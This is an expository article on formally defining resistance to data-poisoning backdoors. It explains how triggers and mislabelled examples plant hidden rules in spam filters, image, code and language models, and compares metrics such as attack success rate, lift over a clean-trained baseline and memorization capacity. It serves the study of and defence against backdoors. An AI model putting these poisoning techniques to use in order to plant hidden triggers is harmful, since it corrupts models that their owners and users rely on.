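# Formal definitions of backdoor resistance in models trained on poisoned data

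## How a backdoor is planted through training data

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model do what an attacker wants when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. An attacker can plant a backdoor without modifying the model directly, by getting a small number of doctored examples into the data that someone else trains it on. Tampering with training data in this way is called data poisoning. A model resists a backdoor to the extent that training on poisoned data fails to install the hidden rule. Most of the difficulty in defining resistance precisely is in specifying how much of the data the attacker controls, which changes the attacker may make, and which model to compare the result with.

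Most of the formal work concerns supervised learning. A training algorithm receives a list of examples, each with an input and a label (the supposedly correct answer for that input). For a spam filter, the inputs are emails and the labels are "spam" and "not spam". The algorithm adjusts a model to minimize a loss function, which measures the mismatch between the model's answers and the labels. The basic procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct.

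Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use a spam filter as their example. The attacker takes ordinary spam, adds a mark that no reader would notice, labels the messages "not spam" and gets them into the training set. Suppose the set holds 10,000 emails, of which 50 are the attacker's. A filter that recognises spam perfectly and ignores the mark gets those 50 wrong, a training error of 0.5%. A filter that applies the same rule but lets through anything with the mark gets all 10,000 right, so training favours it. Ordinary mail never contains the mark, so the extra rule doesn't change the filter's results there, and an owner who tests it on clean messages sees nothing wrong. Manoj and Blum call this "learning two classifiers in one".

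*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) gives one reason why even 50 examples out of 10,000 matter. With the usual loss functions, each training step gives more weight to the examples that the model currently gets wrong. The model gets the mislabelled spam wrong until it finds something that predicts the label, and the mark is the one thing that all 50 messages share.

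A filter can also reach zero training error by memorising the 50 messages one by one. That filter would still block a new spam message with the mark on it, so the attacker would have gained almost nothing. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) therefore treats generalisation as the feature that separates backdoors from attacks that only make a model memorise particular inputs. Both filters have zero training error, so telling them apart requires testing them on new inputs that carry the trigger.

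*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes a passive and an active way for an outsider to get data into a training set. Attackers can leave corrupted data on the web for automated collectors to pick up, or they can send samples directly to a system that learns from what it receives, as spam filters and some chatbots do. Poisoning of this kind is older than backdoors. The survey recounts a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores messages by their words. The attacker filled messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate email, which raised the spam score of legitimate mail. The owner will notice such general damage fairly soon, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

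Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. They added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a corner that was always dark in the clean images, and trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. On images with the added pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time. The researchers also built a detector for American traffic signs that read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when a small sticker image was added to them.

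Later in 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, described a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the training data and could only add samples. Adding around 50 samples to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images was enough to make the network identify more than 90% of test images showing a particular pair of glasses as a person the attacker had chosen.

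### Notation

The clean set S is the training data without the attacker's changes, and the poisoned set S_P is the training data with them. The training algorithm A turns a dataset into a model, so A(S) is the clean-trained model and A(S_P) is the poison-trained model. The trigger function τ adds the trigger to an input: if x is an email, τ(x) is the same email with the mark. The target t is the output the attacker wants on triggered inputs, which is "not spam" in the example. For a language model, t is usually a behaviour, such as refusing to answer or producing gibberish, instead of a label.

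The training algorithm A is usually randomised, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two runs on the same S_P can give different models, so a statement about A(S_P) should refer to an average or a probability over runs. The owner of a poisoned dataset has only S_P, whereas researchers can also train A(S) for comparison because they did the poisoning themselves and kept the original data.

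The standard measure of the attacker's success is the attack success rate. In the form that Tsipras and colleagues give, rewritten in these symbols, it is

Pr[ A(S_P)(τ(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

the probability that the poison-trained model gives the target output on a triggered test input x, counting only inputs whose true label y is something other than t. The condition matters. Without it, a perfectly clean filter tested on mail that is half legitimate would score about 50%, simply for letting the legitimate half through.

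Notation varies between papers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, for instance, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use S_P more narrowly, for the clean examples that the attacker picks for poisoning. Their τ can change the label as well as the input.

### The choices in a formal definition

The notation reflects assumptions about what the attacker may do, and these assumptions differ among papers that appear to study the same attack. The table sets out four cases. The fourth paper in it is Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*.

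| Paper | How the poison gets in | Budget | Which examples | Label they carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manoj and Blum | Added to the clean set | A count, m | Random, from the class other than t | t |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Replaces clean examples | A share, at most α | The attacker's choice | Set by the trigger function |
| Wang and colleagues | Alters clean examples in place | A probability, ρ, for each example | Random, from either class | t |
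| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Injected into the training set | A share, p | Random in their experiments | The attacker's label, which may equal the true one |

The poisoned share of a training set depends on whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. If the attacker adds m poisoned examples to n clean ones, the share is m/(n + m). If the attacker replaces m of the n, it is m/n. The two are nearly equal when m is small relative to n, but at higher rates the difference can cause confusion. Gu and colleagues state their rate as a fraction p of the original training set and add that many triggered copies, so p = 10% means that about 9.1% of the final set is poisoned.

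Replacement removes some clean examples, so A(S_P) learns from slightly fewer of them than A(S), whereas addition keeps them all. In the digit experiment, the network saw some images twice, once unmodified with the correct label and once with the trigger and the wrong label, so only the trigger could explain the change of label. I expect neither effect to matter much at a budget of half a percent, but both can affect comparisons of A(S) with A(S_P).

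An attacker's budget can be defined as a count of poisoned examples or as a share of the dataset. In the spam example, the budget is 50 emails, or 0.5% of 10,000. If the owner doubles the dataset with clean mail, an attacker limited to 50 emails can still place 50, which are now 0.25% of the data, while an attacker limited to 0.5% can place 100. Whether collecting more clean data is a defence therefore depends on whether the count or the share governs the attack. Fixing only one of them in a definition assumes an answer, perhaps unintentionally.

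Manoj and Blum show that an attack's success can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. For a family of classifiers with more features than the clean data uses, they prove that an attack succeeds once the number of poisoned examples reaches the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε. Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure, δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. This number does not depend on the size of the clean set, so the attack still works as the clean set grows without limit and the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues instead hold the poisoned share ρ fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the dataset. The two papers' theorems seem to conflict only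 because "more data" means more clean examples in the first and more of both kinds in the second. Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples predicts success in language models has to be determined by experiment.

The amount of poison can be measured as a count of examples or as a share of the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reason that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the number of compromised examples, since each one requires maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators, which supports using a count. They nonetheless measure attacks by share, which lets them compare different attacks on one scale. For a dataset of fixed size, the two measures are equivalent. A share also depends on which set of examples is used as the denominator. In the face-recognition experiment, Chen and colleagues balanced an uneven dataset by drawing 90 images per person, 115,470 in all,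 for each pass through the data. The share of poison among the stored images therefore differed from the share among the images used in training.

**Random or chosen examples.** In the set-up of Wang and colleagues a biased coin decides the fate of each example. With probability ρ the input shifts by a fixed vector η, which is the trigger, and the label becomes t whatever it was before. The number of poisoned examples is then itself random: with 10,000 emails and ρ = 0.005 it averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. What this buys is clean mathematics. Each example in S_P is an independent draw from the mixture

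(1 − ρ) · (clean distribution) + ρ · (triggered distribution),

and the ordinary tools of statistics apply to it. Manoj and Blum also draw at random, but only from the class other than t, so every poisoned example in their framework has a false label. Under the coin flip some do not, because some of the triggered emails were legitimate to begin with.

Khaddaj and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who sees the whole clean set and chooses which examples to poison, up to the share α. If poisoning random examples succeeds, this attacker can do at least as well. A clever selection might still succeed where a random one fails, so a guarantee of resistance has to cover the most effective selection.

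The spam attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned emails carry false labels. Its weakness is that anyone who reads the emails can see that the labels are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues tested how easily such poisoned examples can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to compute the loss on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and looked at the 300 images with the highest loss. About 20 of these were poisoned, and their labels were plainly wrong.

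In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human. The simplest version, which puts the mark only on legitimate email and keeps the label "not spam", mostly does not work. When Tsipras and colleagues restricted the standard image attack to correctly labelled pictures, only one target class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. As the account of training above implies, the model can already classify a legitimate email correctly from its ordinary words, so relying on the mark would not improve its predictions on the training data. The image attack succeeded only after they also altered the pictures to make the ordinary content harder to classify, while ensuring that a person would still agree with the labels.

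In practice, attackers often cannot choose the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus tools assign the labels. It adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. A limit of 50 poisoned samples therefore typically restricts a clean-label attacker more than one who controls the labels, and a figure for one setting is a poor guide to the other.

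Manoj and Blum require that a trigger be innocuous, meaning that it doesn't change an input's true label. This excludes cases such as a "trigger" that replaces the whole text of a spam message with a genuine newsletter, which a filter would be right to let through. If h* is the rule that gives the true labels, a trigger function τ is fully consistent when h*(τ(x)) = h*(x) for every input x. They also define a weaker version in which this holds for all but a fraction β of inputs drawn from the real distribution.

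A linear classifier shows that the condition is not hard to meet. Let the true label be the sign of ⟨w*, x⟩, a weighted sum of the input's features, and let the trigger add a fixed vector η to x. The triggered input's score is ⟨w*, x⟩ + ⟨w*, η⟩. If η is perpendicular to w*, the second term is zero, so the true label stays the same however large η is. An innocuous trigger can also be perceptible, like the glasses in the face-recognition attack.

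Not every paper imposes the condition. Wang and colleagues allow η to be any vector and score the model's outputs on triggered inputs against t, regardless of the shifted input's true label. This makes no difference when the shift is small, but when it is large, an attack could count as successful under their definition even if the model answers correctly.

**Data only.** The last choice is what the attacker can change besides the data. Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers who only poison the data, attackers who also interfere with training, and attackers who modify the model directly. In the original demonstration, Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor, so their attacker could also change the training procedure or set the weights by hand. In some of the digit experiments, they adjusted the step size and batch size to get training to converge.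 All four papers in the table confine the attacker to the data. The algorithm A is then untampered and the same for S and S_P, so any systematic difference between the two models comes from the poison. Attacks that edit the weights need a different kind of definition, because a limit on poisoned examples doesn't restrict changes to the weights.

Even a data-only attacker must both poison the training data and see that the mark is put on the spam that is to get through. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assume no knowledge of the model or the training set. Tsipras and colleagues generally assume full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most practitioners use the same standard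 ones, and Manoj and Blum assume the attacker knows the data distribution and the true labelling rule. A demonstration that attacks are possible is more striking when the attacker knows little, but a claim of resistance should assume that the attacker knows everything.

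## What it means for a trained model to resist a trigger

To find out what poison did to a model, researchers compare two models on two kinds of input. They train one model on the clean set and one on the poisoned set, then test both on the same inputs with and without the trigger. For the spam filter, the comparison has four cells:

| | Ordinary spam, x | Spam with the mark, τ(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
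| Clean-trained filter, A(S) | Normal performance | The mark's effect without any poison |
| Poison-trained filter, A(S_P) | What an owner's tests on clean mail cover | The attacker's result |

The attack success rate describes only the bottom-right cell. A high rate may come from the poison, from the mark itself, or from a filter that lets a lot of spam through anyway.

Khaddaj and colleagues have a compact notation for the cells. For a training set S and a test set S′,

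Perf(S → S′) = (1/|S′|) · Σ f(z; S),

where the sum runs over the examples z in S′, and f(z; S) measures how well a model trained on S does on z. One choice for f is the probability, over the randomness of training, that the model gives z its label. Perf is then the expected accuracy on S′. With S_P standing for the whole poisoned set, their two conditions for a successful attack are

- effectiveness: Perf(S_P → τ(S′)) is large;
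- imperceptibility: Perf(S_P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′).

Because their trigger function also sets the label to t, high "performance" on τ(S′) means that the model gives the attacker's answer.

These conditions leave out Perf(S → τ(S′)), the performance of the clean-trained model on triggered inputs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) likewise defines a successful attack by a high success rate on triggered inputs and preserved performance on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues include this case later in their paper. They write g(k) for the average output on triggered examples when k training examples carry the trigger, and they take effectiveness to imply that g(|P|) − g(0) is large, where |P| is the number of poisoned examples. They assume that g(0) is small, because otherwise they would consider the model compromised before any poisoning. This assumption is reasonable for a bright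 pixel in the corner of an image, but it fails for a natural trigger, a pattern that steers the clean-trained model's output although nobody planted it.

### Three definitions of resistance

A definition of resistance has to specify whether to compare the poison-trained model's answer with the true label, the attacker's target or the clean-trained model's answer.

Under *correctness*, a model resists if it still gives triggered inputs their true label:

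Pr[ A(S_P)(τ(x)) = y ] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here (x, y) is a random test example and ε is a small tolerance. The right answer is still y if the trigger is innocuous. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, calls this probability robust accuracy, while *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls it poisoned accuracy.

Under *target avoidance*, a model resists if it rarely gives the attacker's answer:

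Pr[ A(S_P)(τ(x)) = t | y ≠ t ] ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the attack success rate.

Under *clean agreement*, a model resists if it answers triggered inputs as the clean-trained model would:

Pr[ A(S_P)(τ(x)) = A(S)(τ(x)) ] ≥ 1 − ε.

A looser version of clean agreement compares attack success rates instead of individual answers. The lift over the clean baseline is the poison-trained model's attack success rate minus the clean-trained model's rate on the same triggered inputs. The poison-trained model resists the trigger if the lift is at most ε. Wang and colleagues instead use risk, the expected loss on each kind of input.

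With only two labels, correctness and target avoidance are equivalent for inputs outside the target class, because spam with the trigger must be labeled "spam" if it isn't labeled "not spam". With more labels, correctness is stricter. If a sign classifier labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as "yield", it has avoided the target label "speed limit", but the label is still wrong and the car doesn't stop.

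Clean agreement guarantees correct answers only where the clean-trained model is correct. If that model errs on a share e of triggered inputs, and the two models disagree on a share a, the poison-trained model errs on at most e + a. The lift can't exceed the attack success rate, because the baseline subtracted from that rate can't be negative. A success rate near zero therefore rules out a large lift, but a high rate doesn't prove that the lift is large, because the baseline may also be high.

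The table applies the definitions to four invented cases, each with 1,000 triggered inputs from outside the target class. For each case, it lists how many inputs the model classifies correctly, assigns to the target class, or gets wrong in some other way.

| Case | Clean-trained: right / target / other | Poison-trained: right / target / other | Success rate | Lift | Right answers | Highest possible agreement |
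| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading trigger | 600 / 400 / 0 | 580 / 420 / 0 | 42% | 2 points | 58% | 98% |
| Shared mistakes | 700 / 0 / 300 | 700 / 0 / 300 | 0% | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Damage off target | 950 / 10 / 40 | 500 / 10 / 490 | 1% | 0 | 50% | 55% |
| Better than clean | 600 / 400 / 0 | 950 / 50 / 0 | 5% | −35 points | 95% | 65% |

With the misleading trigger, an attacker gets the target answer 42% of the time, but would get it 40% of the time without poisoning the training data. In 1,000 attempts, that is 420 failures, 20 of them due to poisoning. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model should consider all 420, while someone judging whether the dataset did any harm should consider the extra 20.

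The poison-trained and clean-trained models can make the same mistakes. Suppose neither was trained on stop signs with stickers, and both misread the same 300 of 1,000 such signs as yield signs. The poison-trained model agrees with the clean-trained one on every sign and never gives the target answer, so the poison is harmless, but the model is still unsafe to use because it is wrong 30% of the time.

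Neither the success rate nor the lift measures off-target damage, where the trigger causes a wrong answer other than the attacker's target. A defence could cause this damage by stopping the trigger from producing the target without restoring the right answer. The model in the last row fails a two-sided agreement test because it performs better than the clean-trained model, which is not a security failure.

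Lift also doesn't measure how many answers changed. With the misleading trigger, the 420 inputs need not include the original 400. If the two groups don't overlap, the models disagree on 820 of the 1,000 inputs, but the lift is still 2 points.

### Measuring the clean baseline

The misleading trigger has a close counterpart in real data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) reports clean baselines for a model that classifies code as vulnerable or safe. With an inert statement as the trigger, the clean-trained model already labeled 56.7% of vulnerable programs as safe. It was a weak classifier, with 63.1% accuracy on ordinary programs. When a randomly chosen 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, the rate averaged 60.6%, a lift of 3.9 points. The standard deviation over five poisoned runs was 7 points, so the standard error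 of that average is about 3 points, and the lift is hard to distinguish from zero. For a trigger that rewrites a number as an equivalent expression, the lift was negative: the poison-trained models averaged 53.8%, against a clean baseline of 58.1%.

The same model had baselines of about 8% when it judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. For code repair, the baseline was essentially zero because success required reproducing the attacker's patch exactly, which an unpoisoned model would almost never do. Subtracting the baseline therefore matters most for weak models with few possible outputs, and matters little when the target is a long, specific text.

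For language models, *PoisonBench* (2024) includes the subtraction in its score. In one of its attacks, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular entity. Attack success is the poisoned model's frequency of mentions with the trigger, minus the frequency for a clean model trained with an identical set-up. Stealthiness is 1 minus the absolute difference in mention frequency between the poisoned model without the trigger and the clean model. Both formulas use the same clean frequency, which is valid only if the trigger doesn't change the clean model's behaviour. For attacks that degrade the answers, the benchmark replaces the frequency with a grade from a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, so lift can be measured even when no single answer is correct.

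*BackdoorLLM* (2024) instead compares the poison-trained model with itself, with and without the trigger. In its sentiment-classification tests, the trigger raises the rate of target answers from about 50–58% to nearly 100%. This comparison needs no second training run, but it attributes the trigger's entire effect to the poison. Suppose that in the misleading-trigger case, both models give the target answer on 50 of the 1,000 inputs when the trigger is absent. The trigger then adds 370 target answers in the poison-trained model and 350 in the clean-trained model.

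Papers also differ in which inputs they count. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, restricts the attack success rate for classifiers to inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) counts the inputs that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it, and divides by all test inputs. Both measures, like the standard success rate, are distinct from the lift. If the 50 inputs above are among the 420, the standard success rate is 42%, the survey's version is 370/950, or 38.9%, and Jin and colleagues' version is 37%.

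### Chance differences between training runs

Clean agreement as written is too strict, because two models trained on the same clean set would often fail it. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, varying only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Individual predictions varied much more, and one picture was labeled correctly in only 36.2% of runs. Jordan cites earlier work showing that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as either one errs, which here would be on about 5.6% of pictures. Two clean-trained models would therefore fail clean agreement with ε set at 1%. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) uses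 the term churn for such differences, which can be large even between models of equal accuracy.

Relaxing the definition to allow as much disagreement between a poisoned run and a clean run as there is between two clean runs can miss a real backdoor. Suppose half of all clean runs send a certain triggered input to the target, while every poisoned run does. Two clean runs disagree on this input half the time, and so do a clean run and a poisoned run. The poison has raised the probability of the target output from one half to one without changing the disagreement rate.

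Comparing probabilities avoids the problem. For each input x, let p_S(x) be the probability over seeds that A(S) sends τ(x) to the target, and let p_P(x) be the same probability for A(S_P). The poison has little effect on that input if

|p_P(x) − p_S(x)| ≤ ε.

In the coin-flip example, the difference is 0.5. The expected lift is the average of p_P(x) − p_S(x), without the absolute value, over inputs from outside the target class. Rises on some inputs can cancel falls on others in that average, so the input-by-input condition is stronger. A full version of clean agreement would apply the input-by-input condition to every possible answer, not just t.

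Estimating these probabilities requires training repeatedly on both datasets. Jordan found that a well-trained network's underlying accuracy hardly varies between seeds unless the test data differ in kind from the training data. Triggered inputs may well differ in this way from a clean model's training data. The vulnerability detector's clean baseline had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for one trigger but 6 points for another, so a single clean run can be a poor baseline.

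Attack success rates can vary far more between poisoned runs. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each and 5% of the data poisoned. For three attacks, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point between seeds. For the fourth, WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. WaNet warps the image slightly, and the attacker also controls training. The main results table omits the clean-trained model's attack success rate, so readers can't calculate the lift.

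*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks on systems in which several parties hold different features of the same records and train a model together. The attacks succeed under one random seed and fail under another. Their success rate also varies between passes through the data, so an attack can look successful because training happened to stop at a good moment. The paper treats this instability as a weakness of the attacks, but an unstable attack can still be a serious risk to a defender. If one run in five produces a complete backdoor and the other four produce none, the average success rate is only 20%, but an owner who trains once has a one-in-five chance of getting a completely backdoored model.

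For one trigger in the code-equivalence task, five runs with randomly selected poison had a mean success rate of 67.0% and a standard deviation of 43.9 points. With that mean and so large a standard deviation, some runs must have been near 100% and others near the baseline, so the mean describes none of them well.

### Which triggers and which poisoned sets

A claim of resistance also needs a range. In its full form, using lift, the claim is that for every poisoned set S_P within the budget and every trigger function τ in some class T,

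Pr[ lift(S_P, τ) > ε ] ≤ δ.

The probability is over the training randomness of the poisoned run, and the baseline is the average over clean runs. The bound ε limits the damage within a run, and δ limits the share of runs that exceed ε. The definition covers every τ and every poisoned set, but an experiment usually tests one τ and a few poisoned sets.

The order of the quantifiers matters too. In the formula, the attacker fixes the poison before the seed is drawn at random. If the owner uses a published seed, the attacker can look for poison that works with that seed, and a small δ no longer gives any protection.

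*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger relative to a given network, a distance and a target label. The trigger may move an input only a limited distance and must lead to the target label with high probability. As the paper's title suggests, a defence can neutralise the planted trigger while other triggers still activate the backdoor. Testing only the planted trigger would then overstate the model's resistance.

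But the class T can't include every trigger. Correctness makes sense only for innocuous triggers. Target avoidance over all small changes is also very hard to achieve, because small, specially computed changes can fool even clean-trained networks. Lift handles such changes better because it subtracts the failures that the clean-trained model shares.

Resistance can be defined against one attack or a whole class of attacks. *Pick your Poison* (2023) measures an attack by its expected success rate when the attacker can poison at most m samples, but a low rate for one attack doesn't guarantee a low rate for another with the same m. Certificates cover every attack within a budget. Those in *RAB* (2020) establish that a prediction is the same as it would have been if the model had been trained on clean data. The paper's "certified accuracy" counts only certified predictions that are also correct.

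Repeated runs often vary the poison and the training together. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small sets of weights added to adapt a language model, one seed controls the choice of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the data. The spread over seeds therefore combines random variation in poison selection and in training. The paper's first measurements, from a single seed, gave a success rate of 1.7% with no poison and 0% with three poisoned examples. The paper warns that single-seed measurements at widely spaced poison counts aren't enough to distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual one with high variance between seeds.

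### How defence papers state the goal

Defence papers often measure something other than their stated goal. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) aim to use poisoned data to train a model "as good as models trained on purely clean data". Their method isolates the 1% of examples that the model learns fastest, which tend to be poisoned, and later trains the model to get them wrong. Their goal is close to clean agreement, but on triggered inputs they report only the attack success rate, which measures target avoidance.

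Li and colleagues' method lowered the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%. They describe this as close to random guessing, which would send 10% of inputs to any one of ten classes. A clean-trained model is a better comparison. Theirs had 89.12% accuracy, so if its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes and the triggers had no effect of their own, about 1.2% of inputs would reach the target. By that rough estimate, the defence leaves a lift of about 6 points over the clean-trained model. The 0% success rate in their table for clean training data is probably a placeholder, and a single entry can't be a baseline for ten different triggers.

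Target avoidance also needs a cut-off, and papers use different ones. *Pick your Poison* counts a model as repaired if the attack success rate is 5% or less, while *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) counts a defence as successful if the rate is below 20%, so a model at 10% would pass only the second test. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the rate exceeds 50% and accuracy on clean inputs stays close to a clean model's. The unpoisoned vulnerability detector, at 56.7%, would count as backdoored by that test.

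Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, start from target avoidance but note that a triggered input can miss the target and still get a wrong answer. They add a stricter measure, the share of triggered inputs that the system either classifies correctly or rejects. Rejection is useful for a filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person. A system that rejects everything would score 100%, so they also report how many clean inputs the system rejects.

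*BackdoorBench* also favours correctness, so a defence should raise accuracy on triggered inputs by as much as it lowers the attack success rate. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise judge defences by accuracy on validation images, all with the trigger added. One in ten of those images already belongs to the target class, so even a perfect attack leaves 10% accuracy. In one experiment with 5% poisoned data, accuracy on triggered images was 10.7% without a defence and 83.7% with theirs, within one percentage point of the defended model's accuracy on images without the trigger.

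Jin and colleagues state clean agreement most directly, though they apply it to the model's weights. Their defender removes suspect examples so that training gives weights as close as possible to those learned from C, the clean examples the attacker left in place. Matching weights would give matching answers, but the condition is stronger than necessary. Reordering a network's internal units changes its list of weights without changing any answer. Their reference model is A(C) rather than A(S), and the two can differ noticeably because their attacker may replace almost half of the data.

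They also require that the trigger have no effect on the predictions of a network trained on C. That network therefore classifies triggered inputs correctly with high probability, and so does a model that agrees with it. This removes the conflict between clean agreement and correctness by excluding cases like the vulnerability detector, where the trigger works without poisoning.

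## Spare capacity as the condition for a backdoor

Defining resistance does not establish which learning problems allow it. Manoj and Blum answer this question for classifiers with two labels. In their account, an attacker can add a backdoor if the class of models can fit the real data and still have room for an extra rule about inputs that never occur naturally. Without that room, the attack they define is impossible, though a slightly weaker one may still work.

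### A backdoor in one unused weight

Suppose a spam filter reads three numbers from each email. The first, x₁, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the true label, negative for spam and positive for legitimate mail. The second, x₂, is unrelated to the label. The third, x₃, counts a character that never appears in ordinary mail, so the ordinary data lie in the plane x₃ = 0. The trigger adds five of these characters to an email, and the attacker's target label is "not spam".

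The filter is a linear classifier. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and lets the email through if the score is positive. The true rule has weights (1, 0, 0). Changing the last weight to 0.25 gives these scores:

| Email (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Score with w₃ = 0 | Score with w₃ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam (−0.8, 0.3, 0) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| The same spam with the trigger (−0.8, 0.3, 5) | −0.8 | 0.45 |

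The trigger adds 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the score. Every spam message scores at least −1, so all triggered spam gets through. On ordinary mail the third term is zero whatever w₃ is, so clean accuracy does not change.

The clean data place no constraint on w₃, because its input is zero in every clean email. A training method that adjusts each weight in proportion to its input would leave w₃ at its starting value on clean emails and change it only on poisoned ones.

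### The attacker's goal

The general framework has a class H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers, and a true labelling rule h* that belongs to H. Inputs come from a distribution D, and each label must apply to at least 2% of them. The training algorithm is empirical risk minimisation, which returns a member of H with the fewest errors on the training set.

The attacker picks a trigger function τ (a "patch function" in the paper) from a set T of allowed triggers. Every trigger in T must leave the labels of real inputs unchanged with probability 1, but it may change the label of inputs that never occur. For example, if every real input lies at least a distance γ (the margin) from the boundary between the two labels, the attacker may add any vector shorter than γ.

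The attacker also picks a target t and a number m, draws m random inputs whose true label is not t, adds the trigger and labels them t. The attack succeeds if three conditions hold:

- Every poisoned example (τ(x), t) has a false label: h*(τ(x)) ≠ t.
- Some classifier in H makes no errors on the whole poisoned set S_P.
- For every size of the clean set S, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr[ A(S_P)(τ(x)) = t | h*(x) ≠ t ] ≥ 1 − ε.

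The last condition sets a lower bound on the attack success rate without subtracting a clean baseline, which could be high in the spam example. Empirical risk minimisation on clean mail alone may return any value of w₃, including 0.25, since every value gives zero errors. A guarantee of attack success in this framework therefore doesn't ensure any lift over the clean baseline.

The conditions don't explicitly require clean accuracy either, but the second one leads to it when S is large, because the algorithm finds a classifier with no errors on S, and that classifier will also do well on new clean inputs.

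### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor by counting sets of inputs. A class H can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier h in H satisfies

- h(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and
- Pr[ h(x) = h*(x) ] = 1 for x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity, written mcap, is the largest such k. The sets are called irrelevant because real inputs fall in them with probability zero. If a set had positive probability, at least one of the two labels would make a classifier wrong on some real inputs.

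For backdoors, the only candidate sets are those a trigger can produce. Each trigger τ in T produces one set, which contains all inputs outside the target class with the trigger added. In the spam example, this is the set of points with x₁ < 0 and x₃ = 5. Setting w₃ to 0.25 labels the whole set "not spam", and setting it to −0.25 labels it "spam", so the capacity is at least 1.

Capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3: a line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points allow all sixteen. If a class can memorise k sets, then taking one point from each set gives k points that it can label in every way. Hence

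0 ≤ mcap ≤ VC(H).

Capacity can be as low as 0 or as high as the full VC dimension. It is 0 for a class with only one classifier. If every real input is the origin, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin can memorise d sets in d dimensions. This equals their VC dimension, because the task uses none of it.

Memorization capacity depends on both the class of models and the data, while the VC dimension depends only on the class. A large model may have no spare capacity if the data constrain it everywhere, and a model with three weights has some if the data leave one weight free. Manoj and Blum distinguish memorization capacity from the observation that neural networks can memorize their training examples. Their definition requires the classifier to fit the extra sets while remaining correct on the real distribution.

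### Why capacity decides the outcome

If the capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1, a successful attack exists. Some classifier in H labels all the triggered inputs as t and all real inputs correctly, so it makes no errors on S_P. Empirical risk minimisation therefore also returns a classifier with no errors on S_P, though perhaps a different one. By a standard theorem of learning theory, given a random sample of order (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in H that makes no errors on the sample has error at most ε on the distribution the sample came from. The m poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs labelled t, so the trained classifier labels nearly all new triggered inputs as t.

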